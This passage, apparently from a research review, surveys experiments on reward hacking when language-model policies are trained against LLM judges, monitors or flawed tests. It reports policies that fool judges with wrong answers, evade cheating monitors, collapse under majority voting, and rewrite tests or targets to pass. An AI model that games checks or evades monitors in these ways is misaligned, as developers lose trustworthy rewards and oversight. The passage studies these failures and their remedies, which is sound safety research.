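Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to train a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. By itself, the judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems, which resemble those of a hard American school competition. The policy started slightly below the judge's level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of yes votes.

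They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts that carry no information:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, respectively, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the MCC falls from 0.59 before training to exactly zero after it.

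When the judge worked alone, its MCC fell steadily while the reward rose. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6 per cent and then declined, the overoptimization pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. A policy trained on the true answers peaked at 77.3 per cent. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the run and became more superficial.

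When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the policy learned to exploit it faster. That result fits the judge account and the gap account equally well, and the experiment had only one policy. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence about what happens when an older or smaller model judges a newer one, which is a plausible development setting, than about why it happens.

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that learning to exploit a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics. When the reward came from the true answers, it rose much more on training problems than on held-out ones. When it came from a judge, the gains on the two sets were closer, and this difference between the two kinds of reward was sharper when the training set was cut to a fifth of its size. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one question to the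 next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a developer can't count on a larger and more varied set of problems to prevent hacking.

### Training a critic along with the policy

In Kenton's main experiment, the judge also reads a criticism of each solution. The critic is the policy with a different prompt. If the judge gives the solution a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r, so it earns a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. Both roles share weights and train together, while the judge stays frozen.

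A fixed judge falls behind as the policy improves, but a critic made from the policy improves along with it, so oversight might improve too. The judge then only has to check a specific objection, which should take less skill than finding the error unaided. Some preliminary results fit this argument. When Kenton and colleagues used a frozen critic instead, the policy did no better than with the judge alone, and sometimes did worse.

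| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge alone | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. That is only two points, and it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. The critic's effect after the peak matters more. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the policy kept most of its accuracy. Developers who have no answer key can't tell when a run has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful to them than one with a slightly higher maximum.

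The critic also helped the weakened judge, but less reliably. The judge's MCC declined less with a critic than without one, and less still when the policy could write a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge reached with a critic alone. The weakened judge's MCC fell at about the same rate as the standard judge's but from a lower starting point, which led Kenton and colleagues to suggest that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

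Kenton and colleagues mainly warn that the critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, the critic's replies grew until it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They think this kind of training leads to a hacked judge by default unless the players are restricted in some way. They also cite separate work on easier problems, where the policy's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

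In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained two versions of a critic on the true answers. One only had to say whether a solution was correct, and learned to do this reasonably well. The other had to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict, and improved slowly. So a critic may be able to tell that a solution is wrong and still fail to persuade the judge. If this persists at larger scale, a better critic wouldn't be enough, and the judge's ability to follow an argument would limit the results.

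### Making up for a weaker judge in the training update

Developers can also leave the judge alone and change the update. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy makes a large difference to the reward. Their method steers training away from such peaks by maximising

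average reward − γ × (length of the reward's gradient)²

The gradient points in the direction that raises the reward fastest as the weights change, and its length is the steepness of that rise. The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't keep the policy close to its starting point.

They trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on the grade-school maths collection Wang used. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and, unlike Wang's, received the correct answer along with the policy's solution. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

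| Training | 0.5-billion policy | 1.5-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Automatic check of the answer, no penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without any penalty, the larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, even though the judge was given the right answers. The smaller policy improved under the same judge. With either penalty, the larger policy did well and kept its lead. Taken alone, the results without a penalty seem to support the gap account, because the judge was three times the size of the smaller policy and no larger than the other. Ackermann and colleagues report three runs of each setting for the smaller policy but no spread for the larger one, so the collapse may not be typical.

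They also varied the judge for the smaller policy. Training against a weaker judge with the gradient penalty gave the same accuracy as training against a stronger judge without it. Some of the apparent effect of judge capability can therefore depend on the training recipe. Wang used no penalty of either kind, so his depths may be larger than a more conservative recipe would produce.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty could steer the policy towards a judge's error if the error covers a broad region instead of a narrow peak. They didn't see this happen, but the risk may be greater for judges without an answer key, since Wang's judges accepted many kinds of ordinary wrong solutions.

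### What predicts judge hacking before training

Wang's result suggests that developers could predict how well a judge will hold up by measuring its AUC on the starting policy's answers. He also looked for a better predictor by comparing eight other measures on eight of the pairings. The best was the slope relating the judge's score to the chance that an answer is right. He then fixed his predictions and tested them on three judges he hadn't used before. AUC put all three pairs of judges in the right order of depth, while the slope put two in the right order. A random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test was inconclusive.

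Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. Their policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and their seven judges compared its answers with a reference answer. They studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers from the policy were of these kinds, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps when training started from a policy that had never practised them. Lyu and colleagues therefore added such answers to the policy's fine-tuning data at different rates before the loop began.

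In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. The pattern it exploited first always had the highest exposure, which is how often the policy writes the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of the 12. For ten further runs, predictions of the first exploited pattern were made from exposure before training, and nine were correct. Exploitation also began about twice as early when exposure doubled, which was close to the hypothesized timing.

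The judge's accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers predicted which patterns a policy would exploit worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379, because some of the more accurate judges had exploitable flaws. Lyu and colleagues retested two judges from earlier work by Huang and co-authors, who had found that policies still hacked more accurate maths verifiers. One judge was a fine-tuned version of the other and had an accuracy of 97.9 per cent, compared with 93.3 per cent for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one.

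Wang and Lyu seem to disagree about whether a judge's starting accuracy is useful because they measured different situations. Wang's judges had no answer key and often misjudged ordinary solutions. The policy fooled them with ordinary wrong solutions, so a test on such solutions gave a fair idea of what would happen. Lyu's judges had the answer key and nearly all started above 90 per cent accuracy, but the policy fooled them with answers so unusual that an ordinary test would include hardly any. For a strong judge with a reference answer, average accuracy on ordinary cases is probably a poor guide to accuracy on these rare ones.

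Larger judges weren't reliably harder to exploit here either. The smallest of Lyu's judges, a 0.5-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, accepted none of the 14 patterns on more than 0.4 per cent of problems, and the policy never exploited it. A judge with 35 billion parameters rejected nearly all the patterns but accepted one of them on 85 per cent of problems. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a run in which a policy collapsed into near-empty answers that a 72-billion-parameter judge kept accepting, and they found no steady gain in robustness from larger judges. Newer generations of models may be more robust. A newer 27-billion-parameter model that Lyu and colleagues examined accepted no pattern on more than 1.5 per cent of problems, but they didn't train a policy against it.

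Lyu and colleagues tested only one policy size, and they warn that larger policies may find patterns outside the 14 they looked for.

### Judges that penalise cheating in code

In code training, the main reward often comes from running tests, and a judge may be used to catch policies that cheat on them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on programming problems where it could get the reward by replacing the tests. A second model, the monitor, checked for cheating and subtracted a penalty when it found any. They ran every setting ten times.

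The policy learned to cheat in all ten runs without a monitor, and in most runs with a monitor of 235 billion parameters, nearly sixty times the size of the policy. The monitor had been accurate beforehand, but the policy learned to write programs that the monitor misjudged. The monitor's much larger size therefore gave little protection, though it had a narrower role than a judge that supplies the whole reward.

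To find out how much accuracy matters by itself, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by flipping a random 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the true labels for cheating. The monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training, because a policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones.

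A monitor with random errors can work because of how the rewards are set. A program that cheats successfully earns 3.5 points, and the standard penalty for being caught is 3 points. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of the cheating, a cheating program earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But a policy can find ways to evade a real monitor, and if the catch rate falls below about 75 per cent while honest attempts still earn the same, cheating earns more on average.

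Wong and colleagues also compared four large models as monitors. All four had similar accuracy on a fixed test before training, but the ones with higher scores on a general index of model ability lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with the most capable monitor, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4 per cent of test problems honestly, against 12.7 per cent for those trained with the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. General capability, unlike accuracy before training, therefore seems to have predicted robustness, although four models are too few to be sure. Letting the monitor reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

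Evasion also carried over between monitors. In three training runs against the Qwen3 monitor, its accuracy dropped by 43 per cent. The other three monitors weren't used in that training, but their accuracy on the same programs fell by 30 to 34 per cent. Similarly, Wang found that some wrong solutions learned against the larger Qwen judges also fooled a Llama judge, while those learned against the smallest Qwen judge hardly did. A second judge from another developer may catch some of what the first one misses, but it isn't an independent check.

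Making the penalty heavier or more frequent reduced cheating, but it also increased the pressure to evade the monitor. At the highest settings, some policies stopped solving problems and wrote only wrong programs. Easier training problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the policy learned to cheat in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest problems and in every run on the hardest. When it did learn to cheat on the easiest problems, it took about 70 steps longer. This fits Lyu's result that exploitation appeared only on hard problems, since a policy that can often earn the reward honestly has less to gain from cheating. When Wong and colleagues doubled the length of training on the easy set, the amount of cheating hardly changed.

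## Loops in which a model judges its own answers

A frozen judge can be larger or smaller than the policy it scores, but when a model scores its own answers, it is both policy and judge, so the two grow together. The gap account then predicts about the same drift at every size if skill at judging and skill at fooling a judge grow equally fast. The judge account predicts less drift in larger models.

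### Self-rewarding training and its early gains

Yuan and colleagues ran their self-rewarding loop on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, then trained it for two rounds on its own judgments of its answers.

| | Before the loop | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as referee | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
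| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Accuracy on grade-school maths | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The model became a better judge although the loop added no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because judging is itself a task set by instructions, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. Members of the team compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and the model's lead over a baseline grew with each round.

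The gains are less certain than they look, because GPT-4 did most of the evaluation and the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues say may have helped their scores. The test of the model's judging used answers written by people, so it couldn't show whether the model had become more lenient towards its own mistakes. The model improved little or not at all in maths and logic, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the loop mainly helped it use what it already knew. They left open whether a model in such a loop could hack its own reward, and how the results would change with model size.

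Within months, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) raised doubts about self-judging. It studies a model that writes an answer, scores it and revises it, with no change to its weights, and hypothesizes that the scores rise while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Other researchers tried to fix this weakness in maths by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole (*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, 2025). Judging each step gives the model more chances to notice an error, but the model is still checking its own work.

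### Zhou's experiment

Zhou built a self-judging loop for grade-school maths with Qwen3 models and kept an answer key outside it. He made the problems hard for the policy by suppressing its reasoning. The policy had to reply in a fixed format with only a final answer and a trace of its working, and couldn't think at length first. One round went like this:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
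2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without the answer key, and 0.5 or more counted as a pass.
3. For each question, an answer that passed and one that failed formed a preference pair.
4. DPO trained the model on these pairs for up to 96 steps.

Over two rounds with a 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 held-out problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy stayed near 0.20, leaving a gap of about 74 points between the two. When Zhou ran five rounds, the pass rate held at around 0.9 and accuracy still showed no detectable change.

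The new wrong answers were shorter on average than the old ones and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. A filter for length or odd formatting would have missed them, along with most of the errors in Wang's loops.

To check whether the judge's reward was the cause, Zhou repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by about three points, so DPO alone didn't inflate the pass rate. The small gain in accuracy also suggests that a policy with its reasoning suppressed had little to learn from any reward.

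### Larger judges and panels on the same answers

Zhou then had other judges score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The last column gives Youden's index, which is zero for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Youden's index, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion (the policy's own judge) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
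| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges held up better, as the judge account predicts. But the benefit was small even for a judge 3.5 times the size of the policy, although the policy had never trained against that judge. The policy had learned to write errors that a range of models accepted. After training, all three model families newly accepted 255 wrong answers. On 117 of the same questions, none of the three had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

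A panel of three judges from different families did no better as the reward. Zhou set a stricter test by rewarding only answers that all three accepted, but training against it made the policy's wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41 to 73 per cent, and the share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

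Making the judge commit to its own answer first worked, as the independence bound predicts. On 128 problems, its false-positive rate was 0.012, compared with 0.719 when it was only told to recompute the solution. Zhou also tried a version of this method as the training reward, with the judge solving each problem without seeing the policy's answer. In three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This stopped the drift, but the policy's accuracy didn't improve.

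### What happened as the model grew

Zhou repeated the loop at four sizes, using the same model as policy and judge each time. The last two columns of the table follow from the policy's accuracy after training, since the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

| Parameters | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Gap after training (points) | Largest possible gap (points) | Share of the largest gap reached |
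|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 18% | 67% | 64 | 84 | 76% |
| 4 billion | 31% | 65% | 61 | 70 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 32% | 44% | 62 | 67 | 93% |
| 14 billion | 42% | 61% | 53 | 61 | 87% |

The largest model has about eight times as many parameters as the smallest, but its gap was only 10 points smaller. All of that reduction came from the policy getting more problems right, not from the judge becoming harder to fool. By the end, the judge must have been accepting at least the share of wrong answers shown in the last column, since its wrongful rejections can only shrink the gap. That minimum was higher for the three larger models than for the smallest.

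The 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the smallest share of wrong answers at the start and one of the largest afterwards. At that size, the share of the policy's wrong answers that the starting judge accepted rose from 44 to 93 per cent, compared with 60 to 89 per cent at 14 billion. These figures come from only 128 problems, so the differences among the three larger models may be noise. Still, enlarging the policy and judge together gave nothing like the steady improvement that Gao and colleagues saw when they enlarged only the judge.

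Drift also didn't occur in every run. With Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and fell or hardly changed in the other two. Drift was weaker in a Llama loop, where the judge initially accepted only 13 per cent of its own policy's wrong answers, compared with 65 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhou uses the starting false-positive rate multiplied by the share of wrong answers as an early warning, and this product ranked his settings by severity. But a low starting rate doesn't guarantee much, as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge shows.

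When Zhou let the policies reason, accuracy before training rose to between 76 and 88 per cent and the gaps fell to between 9 and 12.5 points. In a run on a modified version of the maths problems, the policy started at 84 per cent accuracy. After training, the judge accepted 54 per cent of the policy's wrong answers, but there were few of them. On a set of factual questions where the policy was 89 per cent truthful, the gap was slightly negative. The headroom account predicts this pattern.

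### Is suppressed reasoning a fair stand-in for hard problems?

The large gaps all come from a model that couldn't think before answering, on problems it could otherwise solve. Nobody would deploy a model this way. Zhou suppresses thinking to lower the policy's accuracy on the same task, and treats the result as representative of a policy working at the edge of its ability.

Zhou's programming problems give some support for this, because they were hard without any suppression. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, reasoning freely, solved about 30 per cent of them. As its own judge, it accepted 45 per cent of its wrong programs. Even before any training, the share of all its programs that it accepted was 27.5 points above its accuracy. Letting the judge pick among 16 attempts widened this gap, although the picks passed the hidden tests hardly more often than a single attempt. The gap therefore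 doesn't depend on suppression, but Zhou didn't train a policy on these problems.

The stand-in is less convincing for the judge, because the 4-billion-parameter model got 21 per cent of the maths problems right as a policy but 93 per cent right when it solved them as a judge. Having the judge commit to its own answer first works well when it can solve most of the problems. A judge at the edge of its ability would get many more of them wrong, so this remedy would probably work less well at the frontier than it did in the experiment.

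Drift could also be smaller outside the experiment. The judge could write at most 256 tokens per reply (a token is a word or part of one), which is short for checking a solution line by line. A judge with more room might catch more arithmetic slips. I think the experiment is good evidence that a policy's error rate limits the drift, but weak evidence about how close a frontier loop would come to that limit.

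### Self-judged training that helped

*RLSR* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from self-judged training without reference answers. The policy was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the policy improved by about 20 per cent over its baseline, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

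That result required a carefully written prompt for the judge. Simonds and colleagues tried four prompts, and the policy learned to exploit all but the most explicit one. They could see which prompts failed because a program can check a Countdown answer exactly. A developer working on a task without such a program would have had no comparable warning.

Simonds and colleagues had a model write its own practice problems in integration, solve them and judge the solutions. It scored 43 per cent on a qualifying exam for a university integration contest, just above GPT-4o's 42 per cent and, by their account, 8 per cent better than the starting model. The exam has only 20 questions, so each is worth five percentage points. The model eventually stopped improving, and they attributed this to the judge, which they never updated.

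Several differences could explain why these loops improved and Zhou's didn't. Checking a Countdown answer takes a little arithmetic, and checking an integral can be much easier than finding it. The judge saw only the final answer, so a plausible explanation couldn't affect its judgement. The policy could also reason at length, so it had more to gain from real improvement. On an easier set of integrals, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were each about 10 per cent, and the policy still improved, although the false-positive rate rose slowly during the run.

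Another of their experiments fits the gap account poorly. GPT-4o judged a 7-billion-parameter policy that already scored higher on the exam, at 50 per cent against GPT-4o's 42. The policy rose to 67 per cent and was still improving when the run ended. GPT-4o was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt than the small judges. Simonds and colleagues find this hopeful for larger models, but say it is an open question whether the ability to exploit judges grows faster than the ability to detect exploitation.

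### When the judge changes at every step

Some loops use a majority vote instead of asking the model for a verdict. The training program samples several answers to a question from the current policy and rewards whichever is most common, so the judge changes with every update. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes such a loop and explains that it should help as long as the majority answer remains better than a typical single answer.

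Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, and other answers the rest of the time. If training rewards whichever answer is most common among the model's samples, then with enough samples the wrong answer wins and training makes it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. If the right answer had started at 50 per cent, the same process would have made the model more accurate.

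Greater capability should help, because a better model's most likely answer is right more often. But a vote among a model's answers almost always produces a winner, even when that answer is wrong. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), voting supplied a training answer for 246 to 254 of the 256 problems in each round, and 70 to 81 per cent of those answers were correct. Checking against an answer key would have removed the incorrect ones.

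A policy can also win the majority vote without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives examples from a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps. The model correctly worked out a mass of sugar in one problem and the top speed of a wheel in another, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its samples agreed, so it earned the full reward. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), collapses under majority voting ruined maths scores but barely changed performance on other tasks, which is consistent with a policy that has learned a trick about final answers and kept its other skills.

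Using a larger model doesn't seem to prevent such collapses. *Two is better than one* (2026) tests INTUITOR, a method that rewards a model for its own confidence. The collapse was sharper at 7 billion parameters than at smaller sizes. Accuracy stayed near its starting level until step 80, then was zero on two maths benchmarks from step 100 onwards. Combining several reward signals avoided the collapse in that experiment.

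The theoretical results are more encouraging for repeated rounds. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a lower limit on the error after a single round, which scales as √(κ/n), where n is the number of samples and κ measures how poorly conditioned the starting model is. The influence of κ fades over many rounds. In the early rounds, though, the model becomes more stable by rewarding its own confident answers. If those answers are wrong, the voting proof suggests that the same process would entrench the errors.

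According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which training without labels works are unsettled. The paper proposes checking whether the errors in a batch of rewards push the policy in a common direction. Errors that push in different directions partly cancel out, which would also explain why Wong's monitors with random mistakes were so hard to exploit.

### What a policy inherits from its judge

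If a trained policy becomes the next judge, the errors that matter most are those it learned from the last judge and will apply to new questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports 814 training runs on what a policy learns from its judge. The policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if a frozen judge accepted it and 0 if not, while an abstention earned 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

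Verdicts on individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The judges' knowledge didn't carry over much either. Policies trained with the answer key or with a far stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than policies trained without outside knowledge.

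The judge's doubts about a whole category did carry over to new questions. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. A judge set to accept only answers it was almost sure of rejected 11 of the 12. After 120 steps, on questions outside the training set, Llama said "I don't know" for 98 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known. It still knew most of them, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 per cent.

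To confirm the cause, the researchers changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers, using a grader that was otherwise as lenient as the answer key. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions on former-state capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. Overall abstention hardly changed, so a developer watching only that figure would have missed the problem. A majority vote of five judges caused the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same answers.

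The policies also distinguished between categories more sharply than their judges did. One judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The policy it trained refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day states. A new judge made from this policy might reject answers about former states more often than the old one did, and each round could widen the gap. This is speculative, because refusing to answer a question isn't the same as rejecting someone else's correct answer, and a policy that still knows the capitals might judge them well.

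The finding that rewarded errors stay with their own questions seems to clash with Zhou's results, where wrong answers became more convincing on problems the policy hadn't trained on. This may be because a trivia answer is a few words that fit one question, whereas a maths solution has a style that a policy can reuse. The form of an answer did carry over in the factual runs. When a grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. A KL penalty also kept these policies close to their starting point, and without it 22 to 94 per cent of their answers to new questions changed.

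In another 446 runs, three smaller policies also inherited blind spots, but more weakly than policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A more capable policy may be better at learning which kinds of question its judge scores low.

Self-judging did well in the same experiments when the judgments were fixed before training, so the policy couldn't change them by agreeing with itself. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model and accepted the most common one if at least 20 agreed. Policies trained on these votes scored within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of those trained with the answer key, except on one set of questions where Qwen was confidently wrong too often and fell 3.4 points short. The vote-trained policies refused only 9 to 11 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals.

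None of these runs made the trained policy the next judge. Doing so over several rounds, at more than one model size, would directly test whether inherited errors build up as models grow, but very few studies come close. Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds at a single size. Zhou covered four sizes but ran only two rounds for most of them. Gao and colleagues estimated the gains from replacing a judge, but they assumed a fresh judge with outside labels, which a self-judging loop doesn't have.

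*RemoteZero* (2026) does replace the judge in this way, in a loop that trains a policy to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The policy draws a box on the image, a program crops the image to the box, and the judge scores how well the crop fits the question. An outside model is the judge for the initial training. After that, each round's finished policy becomes the next round's frozen judge. The reward also includes a fixed penalty for boxes that cover too much of the image. Without it, a policy could satisfy the judge by drawing a box around nearly everything, and a judge made from that policy might also score such boxes highly.

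## Policies of different sizes trained on the same flawed test

When one model is both policy and judge, a change in drift as the model grows could come from either role. Using a fixed program as the judge, such as a test script or a formula, removes this ambiguity. The program has the same flaws whatever policy it scores, so a difference in drift between policies of different sizes must come from the policies or their training.

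The claim that larger policies hack more could mean that they are better able to find exploits, more inclined to use them, or quicker to learn the ones that earn reward. Each meaning implies something different for a self-training loop at larger scale.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more goes back largely to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022). They trained neural network agents from scratch in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for people with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each setting had a true reward for reference and flawed versions for training, nine across the four settings. Some flawed versions gave one consideration the wrong weight, while others replaced the goal with something close to it or left something out, such as the political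 cost of pandemic restrictions.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions, and the amount of noise in its observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. In four of those five, the true reward fell sharply once capability passed some threshold. They call these falls phase transitions.

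In one traffic setting, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the flawed one favoured a high average speed. Small networks let the car merge, but larger networks stopped it on the slip road because merging slowed the many cars already on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because one car was stuck. A developer who tested only the small networks would have missed the problem.

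The other four flawed rewards did no such damage at any capability tested, so a flaw in the reward isn't enough by itself to cause it. The experiment also can't separate ability from inclination, because these networks started with no habits, whereas a language model has both skills and habits from its earlier training.

### Recognising what a test will accept

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tried to measure the ability directly in language models. Their policies wrote programs for competition problems, and the reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite. The suite had three known loopholes, one of which let a program pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They used a full test suite as the reference measure and counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the flawed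 tests but less than 10 per cent of the full ones.

The measure, which they call PRIME, works like this:

1. The researchers collect a fixed set of hacks and show them to the policy one at a time, without any test results.
2. They ask the policy whether the program solves the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and whether there is a specific mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task.
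3. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each reply from 0 to 5.
4. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which all three replies score at least 4.

In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, this score passed 0.35 around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. At the end of training, the results by size were:

| Qwen2.5 policy | PRIME score | Share of answers that were hacks |
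|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 billion | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 billion | 0.78 | 65% |

Beigi and colleagues describe the effect as threshold-like. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, OLMo and Llama families all ended with PRIME scores between 0.60 and 0.65 and hack rates between 45 and 50 per cent, so the effect was not specific to Qwen.

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, raised the PRIME score in all three families, from 0.62 to 0.74 for Qwen, from 0.60 to 0.68 for OLMo and from 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama. The tuned Llama model had the highest score but hacked only 48 per cent of the time, less than the other two tuned models. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly kept it from using what it understood.

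These figures also cast some doubt on the apparent growth between 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion result in the size comparison has the same PRIME score as the Qwen base model, while the 14-billion result matches the instruction-tuned model from the main run. If the comparison mixes the two types, the fairer pair is 0.74 against 0.78, and most of the growth disappears. The jump from 1.5 to 7 billion is much larger and would remain, but with no size in between, it could be a steep but gradual rise or a threshold.

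The measure also has a weakness, because the policy is given a finished hack and asked pointed questions about it. The score therefore reflects how well the policy can recognise and explain an exploit, which is easier than inventing one. A small model that explains code badly would score low even if it could find the exploit by chance during training.

Beigi and colleagues showed that a policy can remain able to hack after it has mostly stopped doing so. After about 180 steps, when 40 per cent of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were hacks, they switched the reward to the full test suite. Hacking fell to 3 per cent, but the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. When they brought back the flawed tests, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

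### Eight models and an arithmetic game

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller and a larger model from each of four families. The larger model did not consistently hack first, which suggests that a size threshold is not the main factor.

Each policy's task is the Countdown number puzzle, set as a small coding project. The policy receives one file with the numbers and the target, and another with the test, and it may edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that everything passes. The policy is rewarded when the test passes. The reference measure checks the answer against the original puzzle.

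The researchers trained all eight models on this reward. They then took the six that hadn't learned to hack, fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and trained them again. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2 per cent of these had passed by cheating.

| Model | Trained on the flawed reward alone | Fine-tuned on the o4-mini solutions first |
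|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Hacked | – |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Did not hack | Hacked heavily |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | Did not hack | Little or none |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | Hacked | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Did not hack | Under 20% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Did not hack | Hacked heavily |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Did not hack | Under 20% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Did not hack | Almost none |

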